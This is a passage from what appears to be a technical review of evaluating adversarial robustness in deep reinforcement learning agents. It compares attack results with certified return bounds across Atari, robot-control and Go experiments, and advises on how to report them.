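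None of the returns in the table is an upper limit on what Yang and colleagues certified. Their main certificates use a much smaller budget, cover short horizons and hold inside a learned model. They repeat the certification at the larger budgets in an appendix, but the differences in horizon and model remain. The example runs whose gap grew with the horizon come closest to a direct comparison, because the attack and the bound share a starting state.

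In another experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of allowing for model error. CAROL normally widens every box to allow for errors in the learned model, but here they certified the agents again as if the model were perfect. The certified returns rose, and on Walker2d they stayed reasonable over longer horizons, so the allowance was a large part of why the Walker2d bounds were low. The general trend across the robots hardly changed, which means the steep decline on Ant and HalfCheetah must come mostly from the boxes themselves or from real harm that builds up over time.

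### Smoothed agents that beat their guarantee

Kumar and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of the two results on smoothed agents. The attacks used the same kind of whole-episode budget as the certificates, and the agents kept adding noise while under attack. The agents did far better than their guarantees. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because the average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of at most 0.016 when every episode ends in a win or a loss. The researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack weak.

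The attack averaged Q-values over 128 noisy copies of each observation, keeping the same 128 noise samples throughout the search for a perturbation. It also used the actual noise the agent had added to earlier frames. The researchers tried several thresholds for deciding which steps to attack and reported the most harmful one at each budget.

The attack still has a flaw, which Kumar and colleagues partly identify. It changes which action is best on average over the noise, but the agent acts on a single noisy copy of the observation, and on that copy the original action may still be best. The attack also stops as soon as the best action on average changes. If the noise is then equally likely to favour either action, the agent makes the intended mistake only about half the time, although the whole perturbation counts against the adversary's budget.

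Making the mistake more reliable would take a large perturbation. Suppose a smoothed agent that sees one frame at a time takes the right action with probability 95% in every state. Their theorem, applied to a single step, implies that an adversary needs a change of at least 1.64σ to lower that probability to 50%. Doing this at two steps would take at least 2.3σ in total, so an adversary with a budget of 2σ for the whole episode can do it at most once.

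The attacker does slightly better by spreading the budget. Over 100 steps, it can spend 0.2σ on each, which lowers the chance of a right action from 95% to no less than 92.6%. The agent then makes at most 7.4 mistakes on average, compared with 5 without an attack. No other way of dividing the budget causes more mistakes.

If this agent also succeeds in 95% of its episodes, the certificate at 2σ guarantees a success rate of only 36%. The guarantee is this low because it must also hold for tasks in which a couple of extra mistakes decide the outcome. In CartPole, an agent that copes with five wrong pushes in every 100 will usually cope with seven. This suggests that much of the distance Kumar and colleagues measured is certificate gap, at least in tasks where the agent can recover from a mistake. But an adversary that can choose when the extra mistakes happen may do more damage than the same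 number of random mistakes, so this is not proof.

The evidence is clearer for Pong, where the certificates were useful for a single point but not for the full game. Playing more points doesn't make the agent worse at winning each one, so most of the decline must come from the proof rather than the agent's play.

The CartPole experiments of Kumar and colleagues also show that a guarantee can look good because it is compared with an agent that is easy to attack. An undefended agent that saw five frames (20 numbers) was much easier to attack than one that saw a single frame (four numbers). The certificates exceeded the undefended agent's return under attack in both cases, but the five-frame agent's return was easier to exceed.

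### Training for a wider margin

Wang and colleagues certified and attacked agents trained with CAMP. In this method, the certified network learns to imitate a reference network, while the loss term λ · max(0, η − margin) widens the margin between the certified network's two highest Q-values. Both networks receive noisy observations during training. The reference network serves as a check that the preferred action is the better one.

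The researchers set η to the full spread of Q-values in the current training batch, so there is almost always some pressure to widen the margin. Changing the weight λ made little difference in most of their tests. For Atari games, they trained the reference network for 10 million steps, then trained a copy for another million while keeping the original fixed. In the one-point version of Pong, training took 28 GPU-hours, compared with 13 for an agent trained only with noise.

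CAMP's largest gain was in CartPole with five frames and σ = 0.4, where it doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1. Its gains in Atari games were smaller.

They then attacked the agents with PGD and with APGD, a version that adjusts its step size automatically. CAMP agents usually kept more of their return than agents trained only with noise. On the highway task, the noise-trained agents lost much of their return at attack budgets of 0.4 and above, while CAMP agents trained with noise were unaffected. All the agents did better under attack than their certificates guaranteed.

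Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between attacked and certified returns. The first is that a certified return describes the worst case, but this is true of every certificate and doesn't show whether the attack missed the worst case or the bound lies below it. The second is that the attacks start spending their budget at the first step instead of saving it for the steps where it would do most harm. This does weaken the attacks, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because the attack of Kumar and colleagues did save its budget for important steps and their agents still finished far above the guarantee.

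The results may also differ for a simpler reason. Wang and colleagues define the attacked action as the network's choice for the altered observation, with no noise term. If the agents didn't add noise during the attacks, the attacks tested a different policy from the certified one, and the difference between the attack results and the certified bound isn't a sum of two gaps.

The certificates were almost bound to be low at larger budgets. In one-point Pong, agents trained and tested without noise won about 90% of their games. The table shows the best guarantee the theorem can give if a smoothed agent does as well, at the four budgets used for the Atari attacks and before any allowance for sampling.

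| Budget for the episode | Guaranteed win rate, σ = 0.05 | Guaranteed win rate, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.11 |
| 0.35 | Below 0.0001 | 0.01 |

These figures depend only on the win rate, so with σ = 0.05 and a budget of 0.15 or more, a low certificate does not show whether the agent is fragile.

CAMP raised both the certified return and, in most tests, the return under attack. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that V* rose, because both results can rise while V* stays the same. If a CAMP agent's certified return exceeded the other agent's return under attack with the same budget, the CAMP agent's V* would have to be higher.

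Wang and colleagues also recorded each CartPole agent's narrowest margin in 10,000 games, which they consider the most important sign of worst-case robustness. It was 0 for the agents trained by other methods and at most 0.0002 for CAMP, so a tiny change could sometimes flip even a CAMP agent's action. The CAMP agents' higher certified returns probably come from wider margins at ordinary steps, since the certificate depends on how often whole episodes go well rather than on the weakest decision.

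### Telling the two gaps apart

A policy's worst-case return, V*, doesn't depend on which attack or proof is used to evaluate it. If a stronger attack finds a lower return, the first attack's estimate of V* was too high by at least the difference, and if a second certifier proves a higher lower bound, the first bound was too low by at least the increase.

Suppose an agent earns 80 under attack and has a certified return of 20. A stronger attack lowers the 80 to 65, and a better proof raises the 20 to 30. The first attack's result was therefore at least 15 above the agent's true worst-case return, and the first certificate was at least 10 below it. The remaining gap of 35 could come from a weak attack, a loose certificate, or both. Sun and colleagues strengthened an attack in this way in Freeway. When they added noise to PGD's gradient, the smoothed agent's score fell from 32.0 to 6.6, so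 the original attack's result had been at least 25 above the worst case.

We learn much less from a failed attempt. If ten more attacks leave the return at 80, they may all have the same limitation. The new method should therefore differ from the old one in a way that could change the result. For the smoothed agents of Kumar and colleagues, an obvious candidate is a trained adversary that takes its remaining budget as an input. To improve on an exact sum over thresholds, a proof method would have to use the network's weights or the rules of the environment.

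The lowest branch of a tree search lists actions that supposedly lead to the certified return. The evaluator can try to replay this branch by searching for an allowed observation that causes the listed action at each step where it differs from the agent's usual action. If the evaluator finds one every time, the branch is a working attack and both gaps are zero. If a verifier proves that no such observation exists at some step, the branch is impossible, and removing it may raise the bound. Wu and colleagues also suggest using the return from an attack as an early upper limit, which lets the tree search abandon more branches.

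A small enough problem can be solved exactly. Over ten steps, an agent with two actions can produce at most 1,024 action sequences, which branch at 1,023 decisions. For a small network without added noise, current verifiers can usually determine whether the adversary can change each decision. At ten seconds per decision, this would take less than three hours and give the exact V* for one starting state. The evaluator can then run any attack or proof on the same agent and measure how far its result is from V*.

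CartPole would suit this test if the episodes began with the pole already tilting, so that ten steps could determine whether it falls. Finding the worst case there wouldn't guarantee that the same attack works on images, but an attack that misses it with only four inputs and two actions is unlikely to find it in an Atari game.

When the attack budget is zero, V* is the clean return, which the evaluator can measure. If the certified bound is lower than that, the gap comes entirely from the proof. For a smoothed agent, the gap shows how much the allowance for sampling lowers the bound. For CAROL, it shows how much the allowance for model error does, since the boxes would otherwise have no width. This test takes only one more run of the certifier, but it doesn't detect looseness that appears only when the budget is above zero.

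A gap that widens as episodes get longer is ambiguous, because real harm can also build up over time. A task made of identical rounds that don't affect one another removes the ambiguity. Suppose the adversary has a fixed budget at every step, and exact search gives a V* of 0.9 for a single round. V* for 20 rounds is then 18. If an attack leaves the agent with a return of 19 and the certificate guarantees 6, the attack gap is 1 and the certificate gap is 12. A whole-episode budget makes the calculation harder, because the adversary has to divide it among the rounds.

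## Which result should count for more

Evaluators often draw a conclusion from only one of the two results. For example, if an agent has a clean return of 100, a reward of 90 under the strongest attack anyone has tried, and a certified lower bound of 10, an evaluator may argue from the attack result alone.

1. No attack lowered the return below 90.
2. The attacks came close to the worst case, so V* is not far below 90.
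3. The errors that the agent will meet in use are among those that the attacks could cause.
4. The agent will therefore earn about 90 or more in use.

Someone who looks only at the certificate may argue the opposite.

1. The certified bound is 10.
2. The bound is close to V* for this policy.
3. An allowed adversary can therefore push the return down to about 10.

The first line of each argument is a result, and the second is an assumption. The two assumptions can't both be true of this agent, and neither the attack nor the certificate can show which is false.

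### When the premises hold

An evaluator can be sure that an attack came close to the worst case if an exact search or a matching certificate has determined V*. Otherwise the evidence is indirect. It is stronger when the attacks differ in kind, are tuned to this agent, and no longer lower the return when given more computing time.

Suppose half of the agents in a group are robust, and an attack fails against all of these and 60% of the fragile ones. An agent that survives the attack then has a 63% chance of being robust, up from 50%. If the attack fails against only 10% of the fragile ones, the chance is 91%. The strength of survival as evidence of robustness therefore depends on how often the attack succeeds against fragile agents. Simpler attacks have a poor record against agents that later turned out to be fragile. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a review of 13 defences for image classifiers,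 all recently published at prestigious conferences, in which stronger attacks broke every one.

No attack can support the third premise, that the test covers what will happen in use. Judging whether it does requires knowledge of the sensors, the surroundings and the people who might interfere.

A weak certificate shows that an agent is fragile only if the bound is tight for that agent's policy. The best evidence of tightness is an attack that reaches the bound, but such an attack already shows that the agent is fragile, without the certificate. If there is no such attack, a weak bound is poor evidence of fragility, because ordinary networks tend to get weak bounds whether or not they are robust. Oikarinen and colleagues note that a verifier may give loose certificates for networks that had no robust training. Suppose half the agents in a group are fragile, and a certifier returns a weak bound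 for 95% of the fragile agents and 80% of the robust ones. A weak bound then raises the probability that an agent is fragile from 50% to 54%.

Undefended Atari agents usually are fragile, so the conclusion is often true of them. But it is the attacks that show this.

### The case for certificates

People who favour certificates point out that better attacks have repeatedly broken published defences, showing that earlier measurements of robustness were too optimistic. Yang and colleagues prefer certified methods because counterattacks often defeat heuristic ones. Wang and colleagues add that an agent trained to resist some attacks may still fail against another kind, or against one designed with its defence in mind.

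A proof ends the cycle of new attacks and retraining within its threat model, because it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. This matters most when the defender has to commit first. The maker of a medical robot can't easily retrain it each time a new attack appears, while an attacker can take months to study the finished product.

However, calling a method "certified" can overstate what it guarantees. Many researchers use the name "certified defence" for RADIAL and other methods that train with a verifier's bounds. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the name because they consider it misleading, since such a method can't provide any certificate on unseen data. Training with bounds makes it more likely that a verifier will succeed later, but someone still has to run the verifier, and its result covers only the states it was run on.

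An agent could run the check on each observation as it arrives. If it would take the same action for every observation within ε of the one it sees, that is also the action it would take in the true state. This protects the current decision, but it doesn't establish before deployment how many decisions will pass the check. A smoothing certificate for the mean return is more useful before deployment because it also covers new episodes, with a stated confidence, as long as they come from the same environment as the sampled ones.

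### The case for attacks

An attack requires only a way to run the agent, so it can be used on policies with memory, policies that search ahead before they act, and commercial systems whose weights are secret.

A successful attack produces an actual failure, so engineers can replay the episode, find the step where things went wrong and train the agent on similar episodes. A weak certificate is much less useful for this, because it may come from a trajectory that no adversary could cause.

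The third advantage of attack results is that they are fairer to policies that are hard to analyse. A company that chose its controllers by certified return alone would reject a robust network with loose bounds in favour of a less robust one with tight bounds. Attacks have a similar bias, since some agents are harder to attack for reasons unrelated to their worst-case performance. But anyone can try a new attack on a trained agent, while a much better certificate often requires training a different agent.

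### The price of provability

Smoothing, the most widely applicable way to get a certificate, used to reduce clean return a lot. Sun and colleagues added noise to agents that others had trained without it, then tested them on Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. The table gives average scores on a scale where an ordinary DQN scores 1 when not under attack. Smoothed agents faced the version of PGD that accounts for their noise.

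| Agent | No attack | PGD, 0.01 per pixel | PGD, 0.05 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, noise added after training | 0.424 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| S-DQN built on it | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.377 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.210 |
| The same, noise added after training | 0.310 | 0.295 | 0.240 |
| S-DQN built on it | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.735 |

Adding noise cut RADIAL-DQN's clean score by two thirds and barely improved its score at the larger budget. At the smaller budget, it lowered the score from 0.947 to 0.295. No certificate could have made up for this loss, because V* can't be higher than the clean return.

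S-DQN makes up for the loss by putting a denoiser in front of the original Q-network, which doesn't change. The denoiser learns to restore the clean observation and to make the Q-values computed from its output match the usual learning target.

Adding noise after training lowered the clean score less on the Walker and Hopper robots. SA-PPO's clean score fell from 0.800 to 0.740, and its lowest score under four attacks stayed at about 0.26. When Sun and colleagues trained with the noise and kept SA-PPO's penalty, the clean score was 0.840 and the lowest score under attack was 0.604.

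Most of the performance loss in these experiments came from giving networks a kind of input they had not been trained on. Kumar and colleagues had already trained their smoothed agents on noisy observations in 2021, so the worst figures in the table apply to smoothing without such training, not to smoothing in general.

The gains under attack are not certified. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by 0.05 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 4.2, but with σ = 0.1, a 95% vote certifies an action only against perturbations of size up to 0.16. The 0.735 in the last row is therefore an ordinary attack result, and a stronger attack might lower it.

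Later work has further reduced the loss in return but has not eliminated it. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a smoothed agent's certified return is still well below what the same agent earns without noise, and that it falls quickly to zero as the perturbation budget grows. CAMP raised the certified return but required longer training.

Certificates that don't use noise have a different drawback. CAROL lost much clean return on only one of its four robots, and its main limitation is that its proofs cover only small perturbation budgets and short horizons.

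### Changes that the budget leaves out

Attack results and certified guarantees both usually concern small changes to each number in the observation. Korkmaz (2023) argues in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* that this focus is too narrow. She changed the brightness and contrast of Atari images, blurred, rotated and shifted them, tilted their perspective, and added compression artifacts. None of these changes requires knowledge of the agent.

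These simple changes harmed undefended agents about as much as an optimised attack that searches for the smallest change to the observation that alters the action. In BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees left the agent with a score of 2, compared with 15 under the optimised attack. The rotated images were also slightly closer to the originals than the optimised attack's images were, on a measure of visual similarity based on an image network's internal activations. Blurred images in the same game were further from the originals, so the simple changes were not always less visible.

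Korkmaz then tested SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, which are trained to be robust, and reports that they were more fragile than ordinary agents. The evidence for this is mixed. At the settings she had picked to hurt ordinary agents in BankHeist and Pong, the agent lost at least 88% of what it could lose in 34 of 36 combinations of game, agent and change. The clearest exception favours a defended agent. With blurring in BankHeist, SA-DQN lost 0.3% of what it could lose, while the ordinary agent lost 98%.

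Korkmaz bases her case on milder changes. When she raised the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 units, the defended policy's performance collapsed almost completely, while the ordinary policy's hardly dropped. She suggests that training against fine-grained perturbations leaves agents more exposed to coarse ones, such as a change in brightness across the whole image. This explanation fits the results, though she didn't test it by training agents against coarse changes.

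None of this contradicts a certificate. These agents are called "certified" because of how they were trained, and the altered images were mostly outside any certified budget. Some may have been only just outside. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, raising every pixel by 3.1 units fits within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 but slightly exceeds the 3/255 used in some common tests. Rotations and shifts can require much larger budgets. Moving a white line on a black background by one pixel changes some pixels by the full 255 units, and a budget that large would let the adversary show the agent any image.

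The remedy is a different set B(s), which both methods can use. Oikarinen and colleagues think that RADIAL could be extended to rotations and changes of colour or brightness. Such sets can be easier to handle than the usual ones. An attack on separate pixels has thousands of parameters at every step, while a change of brightness and contrast has only two. If both stay fixed for an episode, an evaluator can test every combination of 100 values of each in 10,000 runs, which is close to an exhaustive search.

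### Opponents that never touch the observation

Some adversaries act in the same environment as the agent they attack instead of altering its observations directly. The best-known examples are in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo when it searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

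The adversary is a bad Go player and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures while KataGo fails to detect the danger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player, and still wins most games when KataGo examines 10 million positions per move. Its one advantage over a normal opponent is that it can query KataGo's network while it plans.

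KataGo always sees the true board, so a proof that small observation errors can't change its moves would be valid but offer no protection. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains adversarial agents in games with several parties, including StarCraft II, likewise points out that defences based on noise or on detecting altered inputs work only when the attacker manipulates what the agent observes.

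The attempts to defend Go programs are also the clearest test of the argument from surviving attacks. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. KataGo's developers had already added positions from the ring attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues trained another version through nine rounds of attack and defence. They also built a new program on a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's convolutional network does.

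| Defended program | New adversary | Positions searched per move by the program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ring attack, trained in the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
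| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against the attacks they had been trained on. The final program from the nine rounds beat all the earlier adversaries, so an evaluator who reused those adversaries would have called it robust. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games after using less than 5% of the program's training computation. But it won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions per move, so the defence made attacks harder.

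Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and suggest that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program fully. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the defences over their nine rounds.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more hopeful figure in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their network, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, reduced the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 recorded games of the original adversary and didn't train a new adversary against their network. Such training can make a large difference. In Tseng and colleagues' tests of the vision transformer, the original adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 positions per move, while an adversary trained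 further against it won 78% even at 65,536.

KataGo moved to transformers in the summer of 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes the new network as significantly stronger in ordinary analysis. That is no reason to expect it to be immune to adversarial attacks, since the programs they beat earlier were also very strong. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing like a fool, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). This was a remark on a live stream, not a controlled test, but human experts had already reproduced several of the attacks on the defended programs by hand.

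Nobody has a useful certificate covering every possible opponent in a game of this size, so attacks are the only evidence available. Each adversary gives only a lower bound on how easy the program is to beat.

### What each result can settle

Which result should count for more depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its agent earns at least 50 on average against any allowed adversary. An attack that lowers the average to 30 over enough episodes refutes the claim, even if the attack is crude and the agent's record is impressive. A valid certificate that guarantees an average of at least 60 proves the claim. If the attack only lowers the average to 80 and the certificate only guarantees 20, neither result settles the claim, and further failed attacks will make it more plausible without proving it.

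A strong certificate should count for more than any number of failed attacks when judging a safety claim, but a weak certificate should count for less than a successful attack. Both results must concern the threat model in the claim. For example, the adversarial policies that beat KataGo at Go don't refute a claim that it tolerates small errors in its input, and a proof of that claim wouldn't show that KataGo can reliably beat such opponents.

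Ranking agents is harder, because it requires a comparison of worst cases that usually lie somewhere inside wide ranges.

| Agent | Certified bound | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 |
| B | 10 | 35 |
| C | 20 | 90 |

Agent A is certainly more robust than B, since its worst case is at least 40 and B's is at most 35. Agent C ranks first by attack and second by certificate, but its true rank could be first, second or last.

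When the ranges overlap like this, a ranking by attack is fair only if each agent was attacked with comparable effort, and a ranking by certificate favours agents whose training used the same bounds as the certifier. Either ranking should be read alongside the clean return, because an agent that ignores its observations is perfectly robust to changes in them but may perform the task badly.

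## How to report attack results and certificates together

An attack result and a certified bound are most useful when reported as the two ends of a range that contains the policy's worst-case return, V*. Readers can judge that range only if the report states what each end represents and how much effort went into computing it.

### Settle the question first

Before running anything, the evaluator should freeze one policy and record everything that affects its actions: the weights, any noise the agent adds, how many noisy copies it uses, and how it processes its observations, which is easy to forget. Robot agents often rescale each sensor reading using its mean and standard deviation from training. If the budget applies to the rescaled readings, an ε of 0.15 means 0.15 standard deviations, which is a different physical error for each sensor.

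A study of a training method has to cover several policies, because each training run produces a different network with a different V*. Andam and colleagues, for example, trained every agent with three random seeds. An average over three policies describes the method but isn't an upper limit on any one policy's worst case, so each policy needs its own range.

The evaluator should write down the threat model and the quantity to be reported in advance. The quantity is usually the mean undiscounted return over a stated number of steps and set of starting states. Anyone who chooses these details after seeing the results can pick the version that makes the agent look best.

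### Plot every result against the budget

The clean return, the reward under attack and the certified bound should be reported on the same scale, over a range of perturbation budgets starting at zero. The table shows all three for the ten-step example, where the policy subtracts its observation from the state. The attack is uniform random noise, and the certified bound comes from propagating boxes of possible states through the exact dynamics.

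| Budget per step | Reward under random noise | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (clean return) | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 8.75 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 (vacuous) |

The lowest possible return here is 0. A line at that level on the plot shows readers where the certificate becomes vacuous. Some tasks have no obvious lowest return, such as those where a robot earns reward by moving forward but can also run backwards. In those cases, the evaluator can train an agent to earn as little as possible and mark its return on the plot. A certified bound below that mark has little practical value.

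Comparing two agents at a single attack budget can be misleading. On the robot Hopper, Andam and colleagues found that under Robust SARSA (RS) attacks their own method, Advis, was 640 points ahead of SA-Reg at a budget of 0.05 but only 37 points ahead at 0.1.

An evaluator who plots results over a range of budgets can use the result at one budget to correct the result at another, without further experiments. An attack that stays within a small budget also stays within any larger one, so if attacks leave the agent with a return of 60 at a budget of 0.05 and 65 at 0.1, the evaluator should plot 60 at both. Similarly, a bound certified at 0.1 also holds at 0.05 for the same policy.

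### List the attacks

Andam and colleagues complain that earlier studies often leave out the attack settings tested. For RS, they list six learning rates, six strengths for the term that keeps the critic smooth, and four speeds for updating a second copy of the critic. That makes 144 combinations, or 432 attackers with three seeds each. Readers can use such a list to repeat the search and look for gaps in it. For example, if the strongest attacker used the highest learning rate on the list, the evaluator should have tried higher ones.

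For each family of attacks, the report should give

- what the attack minimises, and whether it accounts for any noise or filter that the agent uses;
- the settings tried, the number of seeds and the length of the attacker's training;
- the number of episodes behind each average;
- the total computing time, including attacks that the evaluator ran while choosing the agent.

Attacks can take a lot of compute. In their companion study, Andam and colleagues spent 33,168 CPU-hours attacking eight training methods on three robots, not counting the attacks they used to select the agents.

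Random noise and a single-step attack are worth including even when stronger attacks are available, because they can reveal that a stronger attack is broken. If a learned adversary does less harm than noise of the same size, its training went wrong.

### The mean hides the attacks that matter

When an evaluator runs hundreds of attackers, the lowest average return, measured again on fresh episodes, is the best upper limit on V*. Averaging the returns across attackers can be badly misleading.

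When Andam and colleagues compared five agents under the 432 PA-AD settings, one agent never had a catastrophic return, and they consider it the most robust. Another agent ranked first by both mean and median, although some attackers made it fail catastrophically.

They recommend reporting the minimum together with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. Here, the CVaR is the mean of the lowest fraction α of the agent's average returns, with one average per attacker. With 432 attackers and α = 0.05, it is the mean of the lowest 22 averages.

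Two hypothetical agents show how the measures can conflict. Agent A earns 4,000 against 422 attackers and 0 against the other ten, while Agent B earns 3,500 against all 432.

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| Mean | 3,907 | 3,500 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 3,535 | 3,500 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 2,182 | 3,500 |
| Minimum | 0 | 3,500 |

The ranking depends on α, so a report should give results for more than one value of α, or plot them as a curve. In their main experiment on the robot Walker2d, Andam and colleagues found that Advis did better than SA-Reg for α up to 0.02, and SA-Reg did better above that. They suggest a small α where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where performance against many different attackers also matters.

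CVaR also depends on which attackers are on the list. If the evaluator added 432 harmless attackers to the test of agent A, its CVaR for the worst 5% would rise from 2,182 to 3,070, while its minimum would stay at 0. CVaRs are therefore comparable only between agents tested against the same list. CVaR is a useful supplement to the minimum because it shows whether damaging attackers are common or rare, but an adversary who can choose the attack will choose the most damaging one.

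### Hold some attacks back

Evaluators often train many versions of an agent and report the one that does best under attack. That agent may be robust, or those particular attacks may have missed its weaknesses.

For example, 20 candidate agents might all have a V* of 50. Attacks leave them with returns between 50 and 90, averaging 70, depending on how much harm the attacks miss. The best of the 20 will have a return of about 88, which is the number reported. If a fresh set of attacks missed different things, it would leave the chosen agent with about 70 on average. The 88 is still a valid upper limit on V*, but choosing the agent with the highest return under attack has roughly doubled the expected attack gap, from 20 to 38.

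Andam and colleagues used this kind of selection. They discarded agents with poor clean returns, tested the rest against 20 learned attackers and discarded the agents that did poorly. They then ran the full set of attackers on the remaining agents and picked the training settings that did best. The published scores therefore come from the same attackers used to select the agents. The companion study has the same design, with 40 RS attackers in the first test.

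The bias can also distort comparisons between methods, because a method with more candidates is more likely to have one that scores well by chance. If all the learning rates varied independently, the researchers' lists give 72 combinations of settings for SA-Reg and 324 for WocaR-RL. WocaR-RL still did badly, so its larger number of combinations did not decide that comparison.

Evaluators should hold back some attacks until the agent is final, then report those results separately. These attacks should use new settings and seeds, and at least one attack family should play no part in selecting the agent, because attacks from the same family may all miss the same weakness. For example, even after nine rounds of defence, the Go program's success against earlier adversaries did not reliably carry over to new ones.

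Andam and colleagues tried random batches of RS settings against the PA-ATLA agents, which was close to running a held-out test. None of the batches beat the full grid, which suggests that selection did not greatly inflate those agents' scores, at least for this family of attacks.

Certificates that rely on sampling have a similar problem. Wu and colleagues used 12 noise levels across their Atari experiments and advise choosing the level with the highest certified bound. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, all 12 are guaranteed to hold together with only 40% confidence, and the highest is the most likely to be too high. The evaluator can choose the noise level on one batch of episodes and compute the final certificate on another, or require about 99.6% confidence for each of the 12 bounds.

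### Describe the certificate

A certified number is easy to misread without the conditions under which it holds.

| Item to state | Reason |
|---|---|
| Property proved | Only a bound on the mean return is comparable with an average reward under attack |
| Method and software | Another proof may give a much higher bound for the same policy, and verifiers sometimes contain errors |
| Assumptions about the environment and adversary | The bound may fail if the real environment differs from a learned model, or if the adversary can react when the proof assumes that it can't |
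| Number of samples, and confidence in the whole result | More samples might raise the bound, and many separate 95% guarantees can add up to very little |
| Starting states and number of steps | A bound for one start or a short episode doesn't cover others |
| Policy covered | The guarantee is lost if the deployed agent uses different noise, fewer copies or no clipping |

For a tree search, the report should state the confidence in the whole tree, not in each state. If errors are independent and confidence is 95% per state, confidence in the whole tree falls below 50% at 14 states.

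An evaluator who can certify the return from a single starting state can also bound the mean return over random starts. In a deterministic task with returns between 0 and 10, the evaluator could draw 100 starting states, certify a lower bound on the return from each, average the bounds and subtract 1.2 for sampling error. The mean return over all starts is at least this value with 95% confidence, if each of the 100 bounds is certain.

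### A specimen report

The table below is a complete report for the ten-step example at a budget of 0.5.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Action equals minus the observation; no added noise |
| Task | Ten steps from state 0; no discounting |
| Quantity | Expected return; the lowest possible is 0 |
| Adversary | Knows the true state; may shift every observation by up to 0.5 |
| Clean return | 10 |
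| Attack | Uniform random noise; one attacker with nothing to tune; 100 episodes |
| Reward under attack | 7.5, with a standard error of 0.05 |
| Selection | Nobody used attacks to choose the policy |
| Certificate | Lower bound on the return from state 0, from boxes tracked through the exact dynamics |
| Confidence | Certain, since the proof uses no samples |
| Certified lower bound | 0.5 |

It supports this sentence: "Against an adversary that can shift each observation by up to 0.5, the policy's worst-case return over ten steps from state 0 is between 0.5 and about 7.5, out of a possible 10."

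These results don't support the claim that "the policy keeps 75% of its return under attack", because that is true of random noise but perhaps not of other attacks. They also don't support the claim that "an adversary can reduce the return to 0.5", because nobody has found an attack that does so.

A stronger attack and a better proof would change the sentence differently. The attack would shift every observation by the full 0.5, and the proof would track how the action cancels the state.

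| Reward under attack | Certified bound | What the evaluator can write |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0.5 | The worst case is between 0.5 and 7.5. The policy can lose at least a quarter of its clean return. |
| 5 | 0.5 | The worst case is between 0.5 and 5. The policy can lose at least half of its clean return. |
| 7.5 | 5 | The worst case is between 5 and 7.5. The policy always keeps at least half of its clean return. |
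| 5 | 5 | The worst case is 5. |

The second row shows an unfavorable result for the policy and the third a favorable one, although the policy is the same in both. In the last row, no further attack or proof can change the answer for this threat model.

### When no certificate is feasible

For many agents, no existing method gives a useful bound on the return, so the lower end of the range is the lowest return that the environment allows. Without its certificate, the example report would show only that the worst case is between 0 and about 7.5.

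For the Advis agent on Walker2d, an accurate summary would be: "The strongest of 2,328 learned attackers reduced the interquartile mean return from 4,627 to 2,155. No proof rules out a lower return." Calling the agent "robust to perturbations of 0.05" would overstate what the attacks established. The report should also include the reason there is no certificate, for example that the actions are continuous or the episodes are too long, so that readers don't mistake its absence for a sign of fragility.

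An evaluator who tried to certify the agent and got a vacuous bound should report that too, so that others know which method failed and at what budget. A partial certificate, such as one for a smaller budget or the first 20 steps, may still be useful if the report keeps it separate from the attack results for the full task.

### What current tools report

Software now makes parts of this procedure easy. The table compares two libraries and a website that publish or produce robustness results.

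| Tool | Attacks | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| RoAd-RL | FGSM, PGD and JSMA | None |
| advrl | Random noise, MAD, RS, SA-RL, PA-AD and an attack on the agent's own critic | None |
| CROP leaderboard | PGD | Action radius, mean, median and the return from a fixed start |

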